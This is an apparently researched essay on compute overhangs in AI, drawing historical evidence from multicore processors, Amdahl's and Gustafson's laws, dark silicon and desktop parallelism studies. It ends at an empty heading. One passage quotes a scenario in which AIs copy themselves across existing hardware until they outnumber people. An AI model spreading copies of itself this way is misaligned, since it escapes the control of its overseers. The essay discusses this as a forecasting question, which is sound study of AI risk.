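# When Software Lagged Behind Hardware: Historical Evidence About Compute Overhangs in AI

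## What a compute overhang is and why history bears on it

A compute overhang exists when much more computing power is available than current software uses well, so better software could bring a rapid gain without new chips. AI forecasters took up the idea around 2010 because it bears on how suddenly AI could become more capable. They at first called it a "hardware overhang" or "computing overhang". Software has often lagged behind hardware in ordinary computing, and that long history provides some evidence of how large such gaps grow and how fast they close.

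In *Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications*, Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues (2010) measured how much of a powerful desktop computer everyday programs used. Their machine, a 2009 Mac Pro at the University of Michigan, had two processor chips with four cores each. A core is a processing unit that runs streams of instructions, called threads. Each core could run two threads at once, so the machine could run 16. Word, Excel, PowerPoint and similar office programs kept an average of 1.2 threads busy, excluding the long stretches when the whole machine was idle. Office programs also used 11% of the computer's graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip whose many simple cores, 240 in this case, perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

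This was less clearly an overhang than it looks from the numbers. Spare capacity is an overhang only if someone could write software that uses it to produce a result people want. Blake and colleagues judged that a single thread already ran office programs fast enough, and fifteen spare threads don't help anyone type a letter faster. Video encoding, however, kept eight or nine threads busy on the same machine.

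Researchers measure AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and rate chips by how many they can perform per second. Training means building a model from data, and inference means running the finished one. Both happen mostly on GPUs and similar accelerator chips.

### The argument of 2010

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge had each made a version of. The forecast was that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within several decades, that programmers would probably work out the software within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060.

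Critics usually attacked the second step, since people can own a fast computer without knowing how to write the program. Sandberg largely shared this doubt in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the talk. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg's explanation was that AI depends on rare inventions and on experiments that people must do in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match one thousand working for ten.

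Shulman and Sandberg then asked what each view of the bottleneck implies for the day the first human-level AI runs.

Suppose hardware is the bottleneck, and researchers know roughly what to do but are waiting for a large enough machine. The first success would then take about as much computing power as a project can afford, on some future equivalent of a top supercomputer or Google's servers. Little computing power would be left to run more copies, and further growth could be only about as fast as growth in the hardware supply.

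Suppose instead that software is the bottleneck. Chips pass the required level and keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and researchers find those ideas twenty years after the hardware became good enough, then a budget that would have paid for one copy of the AI at the start of that period will pay for about 1,000 copies (2^10 = 1,024) when the AI first works. Its owners could also run fewer copies, each faster or larger, and use them for AI research. Sandberg used the term "hardware overhang" for this surplus.

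Somewhat paradoxically, optimists about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by growth at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in chips, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and very abruptly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

Others soon repeated the point. Salamon (2011) wrote in an abstract that if software limits AI, the hardware to run it much faster than human speed may already exist by the time the software does. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made the argument again in a book chapter. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) put it most plainly in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, writing that AIs could copy themselves across existing hardware until they outnumbered people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

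Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, made the overhang part of a wider account of how fast AI might go from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as the effort going into a system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Plentiful hardware lowers recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises Bostrom as saying that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

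The discussion under that guide contains what is probably the best objection to the idea of a compute overhang. If hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly substitute for good software, a project would already have been using a great deal of it on the way to human level, so it is unclear why such an easy gain would remain. One participant suggested that a program may be unable to exploit extra machines until some key idea arrives, but conceded that the sudden jump in the ability to use hardware would then need its own explanation. Abstract argument cannot take the exchange much further, because the answer depends on whether capable people do in fact leave valuable hardware unused for years. Past cases can provide evidence about that.

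### Rival definitions

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, stayed close to the 2010 sense. Its *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers produce the software. In the opposite case, developers produce the software while the hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI is rare at first.

Modern AI complicates that contrast because training a model takes much more hardware than running it. A reader of AI Impacts' blog guessed that about 10,000 GPUs had trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and that about 8 could run it. On those figures, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. The reader added that the gap grows with scale, since a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. So even if training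 an AI strains the limits of available hardware, there may be enough hardware to run many copies of it afterward, which weakens the reassuring half of Shulman and Sandberg's argument. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. However, a reply on AI Impacts' blog observed that people now use "overhang" less often to mean that trained models take little compute to run.

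A second definition, in the reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, uses "computing overhang" for cases in which new algorithms get much more out of existing computers, for instance because the earlier algorithms were poor. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for 43,000. The example is weaker than it looks because a factor of 43,000, spread evenly over fifteen years, is about a doubling every year, which is very fast but not sudden.

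A third definition concerns training runs. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman measured an overhang by how much the leading labs could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by using more compute for training. This definition suits the debate over whether a pause in AI development would lead to a later jump in capabilities.

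In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman argued against using the term without defining it. Researchers meant different things by it, and so did the friends Stein-Perlman asked. A plurality said it meant that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition useless because arbitrarily good algorithms would need very little hardware, so a claim that hardware is sufficient is meaningful only relative to a given level of algorithms. If the term had to have a standard meaning, Stein-Perlman thought the best candidate was that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up.

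Replies to the post defended part of what this would throw away. One commenter thought it both intelligible and important to ask whether developers are one or a few findable insights away from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) with much less compute than the largest training runs to date. The same discussion produced a distinction between two gaps:

- A pre-AGI overhang exists if someone could invent an algorithm that reaches AGI before training runs have grown to the largest attainable size.
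- A post-AGI overhang is the difference between the intelligence of the first AGI and that of a better design, trained with the same compute, that AI-aided research could quickly find.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a fairly simple remedy for the missing reference point that Stein-Perlman complained about. It compares the compute that existing infrastructure can support, C_phys(t), with the compute required to run an AI of capability x at time t, C_req(x,t). Developers can deploy that capability only if C_phys is at least as large as C_req. Better algorithms lower C_req without changing C_phys. The size of an overhang is therefore defined only for a specified capability and level of software, and C_phys has to account for electricity, cooling and networking as well as chips.

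### Three kinds of unused capacity

Much of the confusion comes from lumping together different ways in which a machine can deliver less than it might.

Idle capacity is hardware that is doing nothing, or that its owner could move at once from other work. The Mac Pro's spare threads were doing nothing, but for AI chips the second kind of idle capacity matters more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but their frontier AI groups may have used only about half of that. Other users included cloud customers and recommender systems. The chips they used count as idle capacity only to the extent that Google or Meta could reassign them quickly, and contracts may limit this for rented chips.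 The labs themselves do not appear to have much compute to spare. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several worried they had spent too little on it.

When execution is inefficient, a program occupies the chip but runs at only part of its possible speed, often because the arithmetic units are waiting for data from memory. A program's utilization is the share of the chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves. Engineers can raise utilization by rewriting the code without changing the algorithm.

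An inefficient algorithm needs more operations than a better one to get the same result. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that reads from the top may need a million comparisons, while one that repeatedly halves the list needs about 20. The slower program can keep a chip running at full speed even though nearly all of its work is unnecessary.

Gains of these kinds multiply. Suppose a company runs a job on half of its suitable chips, at 30% of peak speed when 60% is achievable, with an algorithm that needs five times as many operations as the best one within reach. Using all the chips would double the output, better code would double it again, and the better algorithm would multiply it by five, for a total factor of 20 (2 × 2 × 5). Improvements can interfere with one another, so the product is an upper bound unless someone has tested them together. For instance,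 an algorithm with fewer operations may run less efficiently on the chip, and doubling the number of chips may not double a program's speed.

Software matters so much here because software improvements apply to all existing compute, while hardware improvements apply only to new chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes this difference explicit. Finding a better algorithm may take time, but once someone finds one, it can in principle raise the output of every data centre in the world as fast as operators can install it.

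### How the past can be tested

*Research topic*, AI Impacts' list of possible studies on hardware, software and AI, proposes a model based on the economist's indifference curve. Poor software on a strong machine may perform as well as good software on a weak one, and a curve joins all the combinations that give equal performance. If researchers could trace such curves, they would know how far software can replace hardware.

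The direct method is to pair programs and machines from different periods. In one project, a researcher would take a problem that people worked on in the 1980s and solve it with modern methods on 1980s hardware. In another, someone who knew only what was understood about neural networks in the 1970s or 1980s would try to match current results on a current machine. AI Impacts suggested using students for this, if their education was "incomplete in the right ways". It guessed that each project would take about 2,000 hours, and that a search for existing cases, such as small modern chess programs running on hardware like that of their predecessors, would take about 80 hours.

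Running a modern program on an old machine shows how much that machine could have done all along. Running an old program on a modern machine shows how much newer hardware helps by itself, which may be very little if the program cannot use the hardware's new features. AI Impacts warned about this when discussing an easier method, extrapolating from small changes in performance. It said such estimates become less reliable over large distances because programmers generally have to design software for the hardware it runs on. It added that the model itself might fail, for example if performance depends strongly on training data or if different kinds of problem behave differently.

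A program from 2020 that runs well on a computer from 1990 proves that the old machine was capable of more than people got from it at the time. But people in 1990 may not have been able to write the program, because its inventors may have needed thousands of experiments on much faster computers to find the method. AI Impacts also listed as an open question whether advances in hardware encourage advances in software. If they do, people at the time could not have closed all of the gap that a modern program reveals.

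A historical case is useful as evidence about overhangs only if it shows how large the gap between hardware and software was, how long it lasted, and what closed it. The size should be measured on a task that someone cared about, preferably as a ratio between what the software of the day achieved and what better software achieved on the same machine. The duration should be counted from when the hardware became common, and it matters because a hundredfold gain within a month and the same gain spread over twenty years have opposite implications for AI. If a single insight closed the gap by suddenly putting idle hardware to use, the case would support the scenario Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010. Years of piecemeal rewriting would count against that scenario, as would a gap that shrank only because manufacturers stopped adding hardware that nobody used.

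## Theory: why programs could not simply use more cores

The main historical case is the multicore processor, a chip with several cores. Intel and AMD brought these chips to ordinary desktop computers in 2005, when very little desktop software could use the extra cores. The companies had no easy alternative, because the usual way of making a single core faster had stopped working.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

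A processor works in step with a clock, and for decades engineers sped up the clock by shrinking the transistors. Robert Dennard and colleagues explained in 1974 why this worked so well, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) goes through the arithmetic. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, typically 1.4, and lower the voltage by the same factor. Then k² times as many transistors fit on the chip, each can switch k times as often, and each switch takes 1/k³ as much energy. The new chip therefore uses the same power as the old one (k² × k × 1/k³ = 1) but does k³ times as much switching, which is almost three times as much when k is 1.4.

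Clock speeds could rise without making chips hotter only while engineers kept lowering the voltage, and eventually they could not. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. This leak grows about tenfold for every 100-millivolt drop in the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. The leak was negligible at the old threshold of around 800 millivolts, but by the early 2000s it used a noticeable share of a chip's power, and voltages nearly stopped falling. Because a chip's power is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, a faster clock now meant a hotter chip, and air cooling can handle only about 130 watts.

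Growth in processor clock speeds slowed abruptly around 2004. Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, an essay for programmers printed in 2005, noted that Intel had passed 2 GHz in August 2001 and, on the earlier trend, should have been selling 10 GHz chips by early 2005. Instead, Intel had just cancelled its 4 GHz chip. The National Research Council calculated that the clock speeds of single processors had risen about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would rise only about twofold per decade afterward.

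Transistors kept shrinking, however, so chipmakers could still fit more of them on a chip. Several simple cores made better use of them than one complex core. The National Research Council reported that if Intel had built its 1989 i486 processor and its much later Pentium 4 with the same kind of transistors, the Pentium 4 would have been about 6 times faster but would have used 23 times the power. With that much power, 23 simple cores could in principle do 23 times the work of one, if programmers could divide the work among them. Reed (2007), in *Multicore*, gave a similar rule that doubling clock speed at the high end multiplies the power by eight. By this rule, two cores at half speed do as much as one at full speed while using a quarter of the power.

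Chipmakers added cores because of a problem in physics, not because of an advance in programming, and programmers had to find uses for them afterward. Researchers at the Parallel Computing Laboratory in Berkeley, California, regarded the move to multicore as a retreat from the harder job of building a fast, energy-efficient single core.

### What people expected of parallel software

The "free lunch" in Sutter's title was the speed that old programs gained from each new machine without being changed. A program with only one thread cannot use a second core. Sutter suspected that many buyers of the first dual-core machines would still notice an improvement, because their spyware could run on the second core. On the 100-core chips that Intel was already discussing, a single-threaded program could use at most 1% of the capacity.

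Sutter thought programmers could learn to write parallel code, but he compared the change with object-oriented programming, which dated from the late 1960s and became dominant only in the 1990s. He also estimated that any new software technology needs at least seven years before it is solid enough for broad use.

The National Research Council was more pessimistic. By 2011, developers could keep two or four cores busy by giving each a separate task, but they had mostly failed to split single tasks across cores. The Council thought that using hundreds of cores would require breakthroughs in languages and tools, and that these were not guaranteed. Similar technologies had often taken a decade or more to develop, and it judged that the research was starting a decade late. Reed blamed the late start on researchers and funders, who had dropped promising work on parallel languages when it did not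 quickly produce commercial results.

Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory planned to have a few experts write efficient parallel components, which ordinary programmers could assemble without having to manage threads. They chose five applications that needed much more computing power, including speech recognition, image search and a parallel web browser. They thought it would be enough if useful new programs could use more cores with each generation, even if some old programs did not run faster. They expected to wait years to learn which of their ideas worked.

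Parallel software was scarce partly because writing it had rarely been profitable. A series of companies had sold parallel computers and failed, since customers could wait for a faster single processor instead. Until about 2004, few people had needed the skills and tools for using many cores, so these were scarce too. This scarcity partly answers the objection that people would not leave valuable hardware unused for long.

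### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

More programmers would not have been enough, because some work has to happen in order. Take a job that one core finishes in one unit of time, and let p be the share of the work that can run in parallel. On n cores the parallel share takes p/n, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The total time is therefore (1 − p) + p/n, and

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If the parallel share of the work, p, is 0.8, eight cores cut the running time to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of the time on one core, so the job runs 3.3 times faster. Sixteen cores make it 4 times faster. Adding more cores can never make it more than 5 times faster, because the sequential fifth of the work takes just as long as before. If nothing is lost to overhead, the speedup also equals the average number of cores in use, which is close to the quantity Blake and colleagues measured on their Mac Pro.

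| Parallel share of the work | 2 cores | 8 cores | 64 cores | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 7.5 | 39.3 | 100 |

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl of IBM, though Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, made the argument in words. About 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs managed data. That share had barely changed in ten years, and the work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose system might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, which limited the possible speedup to between five and seven times. Amdahl also estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance.

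Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to break the limit. On a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, three scientific programs ran 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 times faster than on one processor. Their sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson argued that people rarely buy a larger machine to run the same problem. They keep the running time about the same and enlarge the problem, for instance by simulating a fluid on a finer grid. The parallel work grows with the machine, while sequential steps such as loading the program take about as long as before. Suppose a job takes an hour on eight cores, with 12 minutes of sequential work and 48 minutes in which all eight cores are busy. One core would need 12 + 8 × 48 = 396 minutes, so the speedup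 is 6.6. In general, if s is the sequential share of the running time on n cores, the speedup is n − (n − 1)s.

The two laws are consistent. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson measured the sequential share on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's formula uses the share on a single processor. In the example, the 12 sequential minutes are 20% of the hour on eight cores but only 3% of the 396 minutes on one. Putting 3% into Amdahl's formula gives the same speedup of 6.6.

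An overhang depends on whether anyone wants to solve the larger problem. Scientists usually do, and they had been enlarging their simulations for years. Dongarra's *The Promise and Perils of the Coming Multicore Revolution and its Impact* (2007), a collection of articles by academic and industry researchers, left open whether ordinary programs would grow in the same way. Sutter illustrated why demand matters with the old joke that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. They can produce nine babies in nine months, but this helps only if more than one baby is wanted.

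### Memory, coordination and errors of timing

Both formulas assume that every core can work at full speed, but cores often have to wait for data. All the cores on a chip reach main memory through the same limited set of pins. In Dongarra's collection, John Manferdelli of Microsoft quoted a summary by David Patterson of Berkeley, which listed three obstacles that together made "a brick wall for serial performance": this "memory wall", the power limit, and the exhaustion of tricks for overlapping instructions within a single thread. Adding cores gets around the power and instruction obstacles, at least for a while, but increases the competition for memory.

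Careful programming can greatly reduce how often a program has to go to memory. The National Research Council gave the example of multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, which takes 2 trillion arithmetic operations. If the program performs them in random order, it has to go to memory twice for each operation. If it works through the tables in blocks of 100 by 100, which fit in a small store beside the arithmetic unit, it does 50 operations per trip, so the same arithmetic takes one-hundredth as many trips.

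Cores also spend time coordinating. If several threads need the same data, programmers usually protect it with a lock, which lets in one thread at a time while the others wait. This waiting adds to the sequential share in Amdahl's formula. Cores that finish their work early must wait for the slowest. The Council noted that the first parallel version of a program often runs more slowly than the original.

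Parallel programs can also fail in ways that sequential ones cannot. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter at 10. If both read 10 before either has written its result, both write 11, and the counter ends at 11 instead of 12. The error occurs only when the threads' steps happen to overlap this way, so a tester may run the program a thousand times without seeing it. Sutter knew of many teams whose programs passed heavy testing and ran perfectly for many customers, then failed when one customer installed a machine with more than one processor. The Council believed that only a small percentage of working programmers could write parallel code competently.

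### Dark silicon

Some of the capacity that chips appeared to have could never run. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computer scientist defined dark silicon as the part of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power limits. If transistors shrink faster than their power consumption falls, a chip full of them draws more power than anyone can supply or produces more heat than anyone can remove.

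*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) combined an industry forecast for transistors with data on 152 real processors and 12 highly parallel test programs to find the best chip design within a fixed area and power budget. It projected that 21% of a chip would have to stay dark, or powered off, in the generation due in 2012, and more than half in the one due in 2024. By then the programs would run on average 7.9 times faster than on a four-core chip from 2008. If performance had doubled with each of the five generations, they would have run 32 times faster.

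Power was only one cause of "dark" chip area. The model stopped adding cores once doubling their number would have raised performance by less than 10%, so the dark area included cores that could have run but would have helped very little. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget from 125 to as much as 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold because they lacked parallelism. When they kept the original budget but assumed that programs were 99% parallel, most gained only about 15-fold. Better programming alone would therefore have recovered some of the missing performance, but most programs would still have reached less than half of the 32-fold target.

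These were projections for general-purpose chips, and the results depended heavily on the task. Ray tracing draws images by following rays of light, and a computer can follow each ray separately. For this task, the same method's best design had 4,864 small cores and only 8% dark silicon.

### Which capacity better software can release

Counting unused cores therefore overstates an overhang. Suppose a program is 80% parallel and runs on eight cores. If the remaining 20% is sequential only because nobody has rewritten it, and a rewrite would make the program 95% parallel, its speedup could rise from 3.3 to 5.9 times on the same chip. Anyone with the skill and time could have achieved that gain. But if each step in the remaining 20% needs the result of the one before, or if the chip would overheat with all eight cores running, no amount of programming effort will make the unused capacity usable.

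AI training is mostly well suited to parallel hardware. It consists largely of multiplying large matrices, and the model can process all the words of a training text at once. Updates to the model must happen in order, but each contains an enormous amount of parallel work. The chip also uses each number it loads many times. Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that reading a user's prompt resembles training in this respect. If a chip runs well below its peak speed on such work, better code can probably help.

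Generating text is different because a language model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to load the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and it does little arithmetic with each. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) considers an ordinary processor that can perform about a trillion operations per second but load only 50 billion bytes per second. The processor needs 20 operations per byte to stay busy, and generating a single stream of text supplies about a fifth of that. GPUs have the same problem, and their matrix units often sit idle during long outputs while still drawing power, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026). The imbalance has been growing. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022 the high-precision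 arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Operators can use much of this idle arithmetic by serving many users together, since the chip can then load a weight once and apply it to everyone's text. This is Gustafson's solution again, and it raises total output without making any one answer arrive sooner. *Accelerating OpenPangu Inference on NPU via Speculative Decoding* (2026) concludes that adding arithmetic power brings diminishing returns in the speed of a single answer unless the method of generation changes. In speculative decoding, a procedure that takes little compute drafts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all at once. Diffusion models draft the whole output together and refine it over several rounds. The sequential limit therefore comes partly from today's algorithms, and nobody can say in advance how much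 of it a better algorithm would remove.

This matters for Shulman and Sandberg's scenario because, with present methods, it is much easier to use spare arithmetic capacity to run more copies of an AI than to run one copy much faster.

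## How much of their multicore hardware programs used

University of Michigan researchers have run three studies of how many processors ordinary desktop programs keep busy. The first results appeared in 2000, when few desktop computers had more than one processor, and Flautner (2001) described that study in *Automatic Monitoring for Interactive Performance and Power Reduction*. Blake and colleagues, including Flautner, repeated the tests in 2010, five years after the first dual-core desktop chips. Feng, Pal and colleagues (2019) reported a third round in *Parallelism Analysis of Prominent Desktop Applications*.

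### Measuring thread-level parallelism

All three studies used thread-level parallelism (TLP), the average number of threads running at the same moment while the machine is not idle. In the first two, a tracing tool recorded every switch of a processor from one thread to another. From this record the researchers calculated c₀, the share of the time when nothing was running, c₁, the share when exactly one thread was running, and so on up to cₙ on a machine that can run n threads. Then

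TLP = (1 × c₁ + 2 × c₂ + … + n × cₙ) / (1 − c₀).

For example, Blake and colleagues ran Microsoft Word 2007 on a 16-thread Mac Pro. The machine was idle 74% of the time, ran one thread 22% of the time, and ran two threads 4% of the time. The average over the whole test was 1 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.30 threads. Dividing by 0.26, the fraction of time the machine was busy, gives 1.15, which rounds to the 1.2 in the published table. Word therefore used about 7% of the available threads while it was working, and less than 2% over the whole test.

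Flautner left idle time out of the measure because it mainly reflects how long users take to read and think. The machine was idle 64% of the time when people did the work by hand, compared with 12% when a script clicked through the programs as fast as the programs could respond.

TLP is therefore a good guide to how many processors help while a program is working, but a poor guide to a computer's spare capacity. It also counts a thread as busy whether or not its work is useful.

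### Before multicore chips

Flautner tested 52 workloads on a machine with four separate 500 MHz processors, using Windows NT, Linux, and BeOS, which was designed for machines with several processors. Most workloads had a TLP below 1.5, including Word (1.11), Excel (1.10) and PowerPoint (1.07). The exceptions had obvious ways to divide the work. A hand-parallelized high-definition video player reached 3.76, and compiling many source files at once on Linux reached 3.44.

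Flautner also examined whether users would notice a second processor. A modified version of Linux timed each response, from a user's action, such as a mouse click, until the computer finished responding. Most responses took less than a millisecond, and people start to notice delays only at around 50 milliseconds, so making these responses faster would not have helped users. A second processor shortened the perceptible responses by an average of 22%, or 29% if the computer was also playing music. Flautner concluded that two processors were worth having on a desktop but that four usually were not.

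Developers also had little commercial reason to rewrite programs, because single processors were doubling in speed about every 18 months. Flautner estimated that a second processor gave a program with a TLP of 1.5 a lead of only about nine months, after which a new single-processor machine would run it just as fast. Programmers' time was expensive, and they mostly used threads to make programs easier to organize.

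### Five years after the first dual-core chips

By 2010, hardware had changed far more than programs had. Blake and colleagues ran each test by hand at least five times on the Mac Pro, under Windows, Apple's OS X, or, in most cases, both. They repeated the Windows tests on a cheap desktop with an Intel Atom processor, which had two slow cores and could run four threads.

| Type of program | TLP on the Mac Pro (16 threads) | Share of the Mac Pro's GPU in use | TLP on the Atom (4 threads) |
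|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.2 | 11% | 1.4 |
| Music and video playback | 1.5 | 22% | 2.1 |
| Games | 1.6 | 69% | 2.0 |
| Web browsing | 2.0 | 16% | 1.7 |
| Image editing and 3D modelling | 2.1 | 12% | 1.9 |
| Video authoring | 7.4 | 9% | 3.6 |

Blake and colleagues concluded that two or three cores were enough for most programs. Some of the modest gains in core use since 2000 had little to do with the programs. Core use rose for office programs mainly because a virus scanner could now run alongside them, which comes close to Sutter's prediction that the second core would benefit spyware. On OS X, web browsers made the most use of multiple cores when the user moved from one site to another, partly because a separate thread then freed the old page's memory.

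Programs had plenty of threads, but few ran at the same time. Firefox had an average of 38 threads during a test, but on average only 1.5 were running at once on Windows and 2.2 on OS X. How programmers had written or adapted a program made a large difference to how many threads ran at once. The game *Call of Duty 4* had a TLP of 2.1 on Windows and 1.2 on OS X, on the same computer.

Dividing 16 hardware threads by a TLP of 1.2 gives a 13-fold speedup, which probably overstates what better software could have achieved. The video encoder Handbrake processed 12.5 frames per second on two cores, 26 on four and 53 on eight. Running two threads on each of the eight cores raised this only to 75, six times the two-core rate. Blake and colleagues found that bottlenecks in the encoder's code kept it from using more than eight or nine threads at once on average. Since most tasks divide less well than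 video encoding, a sixfold gain is probably a generous estimate of what a rewrite could have achieved for a program that already kept two cores busy.

The GPU also had plenty of spare capacity, but using it did not always help. The video editor PowerDirector encoded 80 frames per second without the GPU and 131 with the Mac Pro's 240-core GPU. With a cheaper 32-core GPU, it encoded only 51, which was slower than using no GPU. The tests did not include neural networks, which later made heavy use of such chips.

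### The 2019 results

Nine years later, Feng and colleagues found an average TLP of 3.1 across a wide range of common programs. Most programs reached the maximum TLP of 12 at some point during the test. Developers had evidently divided some of the work in most programs among many threads, but the programs spent most of their active time on work that used far fewer.

However, the mix of programs had changed to include newer uses such as cryptocurrency mining, so better software explains only part of the increase from about 2 in 2010. Even with those uses included, the increase amounts to a doubling only every 14 years. Feng and colleagues judged that the GPU was still more powerful than most programs needed, although mining used all of it.

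### When widely used software became parallel

Programmers needed better tools before they could use much more of their multicore hardware. In *Five Years Since 'Free Lunches'*, Reinders interviewed Sutter about the years since Sutter's 2005 essay. Sutter said the industry was only beginning to sell parallel tools that mainstream programmers could reasonably adopt, which he called "Concurrency 1.0". Locks were still the most common way to protect shared data, and Sutter saw nothing better coming soon. Reinders's main complaint was that programmers could no longer track down an error by rerunning the program and stopping it a little earlier, because the error might not recur.

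Some of the most widely used software took much longer than five years to change.

| Release | What changed | Years after 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.6.39, May 2011 | Developers removed the last of the "big kernel lock", which allowed only one processor at a time to run the parts of the operating system that it protected | 6 |
| PostgreSQL 9.6, September 2016 | The database could use several cores to answer a single query | 11 |
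| Firefox 57, November 2017 | The browser could use several cores to work out the styling of a web page | 12 |
| OCaml 5.0, December 2022 | Threads in one program written in this language could run on several cores at once | 17 |
| Python 3.14, October 2025 | Developers gave official support to an optional version without the "global interpreter lock", which allows only one thread at a time to run Python code | 20 |

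These dates make the software look somewhat less parallel than it was. Linux developers introduced the big kernel lock in 1996 as a simple way to support several processors, and they spent the next 15 years replacing it with narrower locks. By 2011, little of the code that mattered for speed still used it. PostgreSQL had long run a separate process for each connected user, so a busy database could use many cores well before 2016. Python programmers could start several copies of a program, or run heavy arithmetic in libraries written in other languages that used several cores.

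In other cases, the release dates make the change look more complete than it was. PostgreSQL 9.6 came with parallel queries switched off, and its developers turned them on by default in the next version, a year later. The standard version of Python 3.14 still has the global lock. The version without the lock runs single-threaded programs, which don't benefit from its removal, roughly 5–10% slower.

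Software that had caught up with multicore hardware could fall behind again as the number of cores grew. In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, an article about how software had used faster hardware, Larus (2009) cited Kathy Yelick of Berkeley, who reported that supercomputer programmers had to redesign and rewrite their parallel code each time the number of processors increased tenfold. Larus expected ordinary multicore chips to reach the first of these thresholds at 8 to 16 cores, and the next only about six years later.

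### Servers filled their cores early

A server, a computer that answers requests from many users, can keep its cores busy without any of this work. In a small demonstration by Flautner, the TLP of an unmodified database on the four-processor machine rose from 1.11 with one client program sending it requests to 1.59 with two and 2.26 with four.

This works because the requests are mostly independent. A programmer can write ordinary sequential code to handle one request, and the server can run many copies of it at the same time. Larus noted that each new generation of multicore chips therefore halved the number of computers needed for a fixed amount of work. This lowered the operator's costs, although individual requests did not finish sooner.

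Larus expected software companies to take advantage of this by moving programs from people's own computers to shared servers, even if the programs remained sequential, and many later did. Neil Thompson, an economist of computing at MIT, predicted in PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law* that home computers would gain only a few more cores, because it is hard for software to use many at once, while servers for search engines and cloud computing would keep gaining them.

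The same kind of chip could thus be mostly unused in a desktop computer and fully used in a data centre. Part of the gap closed without any advance in parallel programming, because work moved to machines with enough users to keep them busy. Companies that run AI models for many users at once are in a similar position to these early server operators.

### What the change cost firms

Unused cores matter economically only if somebody would have gained from using them. Thompson tested this by treating the switch to multicore as a natural experiment, an event that affects some groups more than others for reasons outside their control. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023) summarizes the study. Chipmakers' switch in the mid-2000s came as a surprise, so firms had not chosen their software with it in mind, and only some happened to rely on software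 that suited multicore chips.

Thompson found that later improvements in chips benefited productivity much less at firms with ill-suited software than at firms in the other group. This is evidence against the view that computers had become fast enough for everyone. If no firm had needed more computing speed, the choice of software should not have made a difference.

The comparison is imperfect because firms chose their software, even though they did not control the surprise. A firm that relied on an old single-threaded program may also have been slow to adopt other technology, or may have belonged to an industry that did badly in those years for unrelated reasons. Firms could also replace unsuitable software, which would have narrowed the later difference between the groups. The study supports the claim that the mismatch lowered productivity, but it did not measure how much faster the programs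 would have run if someone had rewritten them, so it provides little evidence about the size of the overhang.

### Hard programming or missing demand

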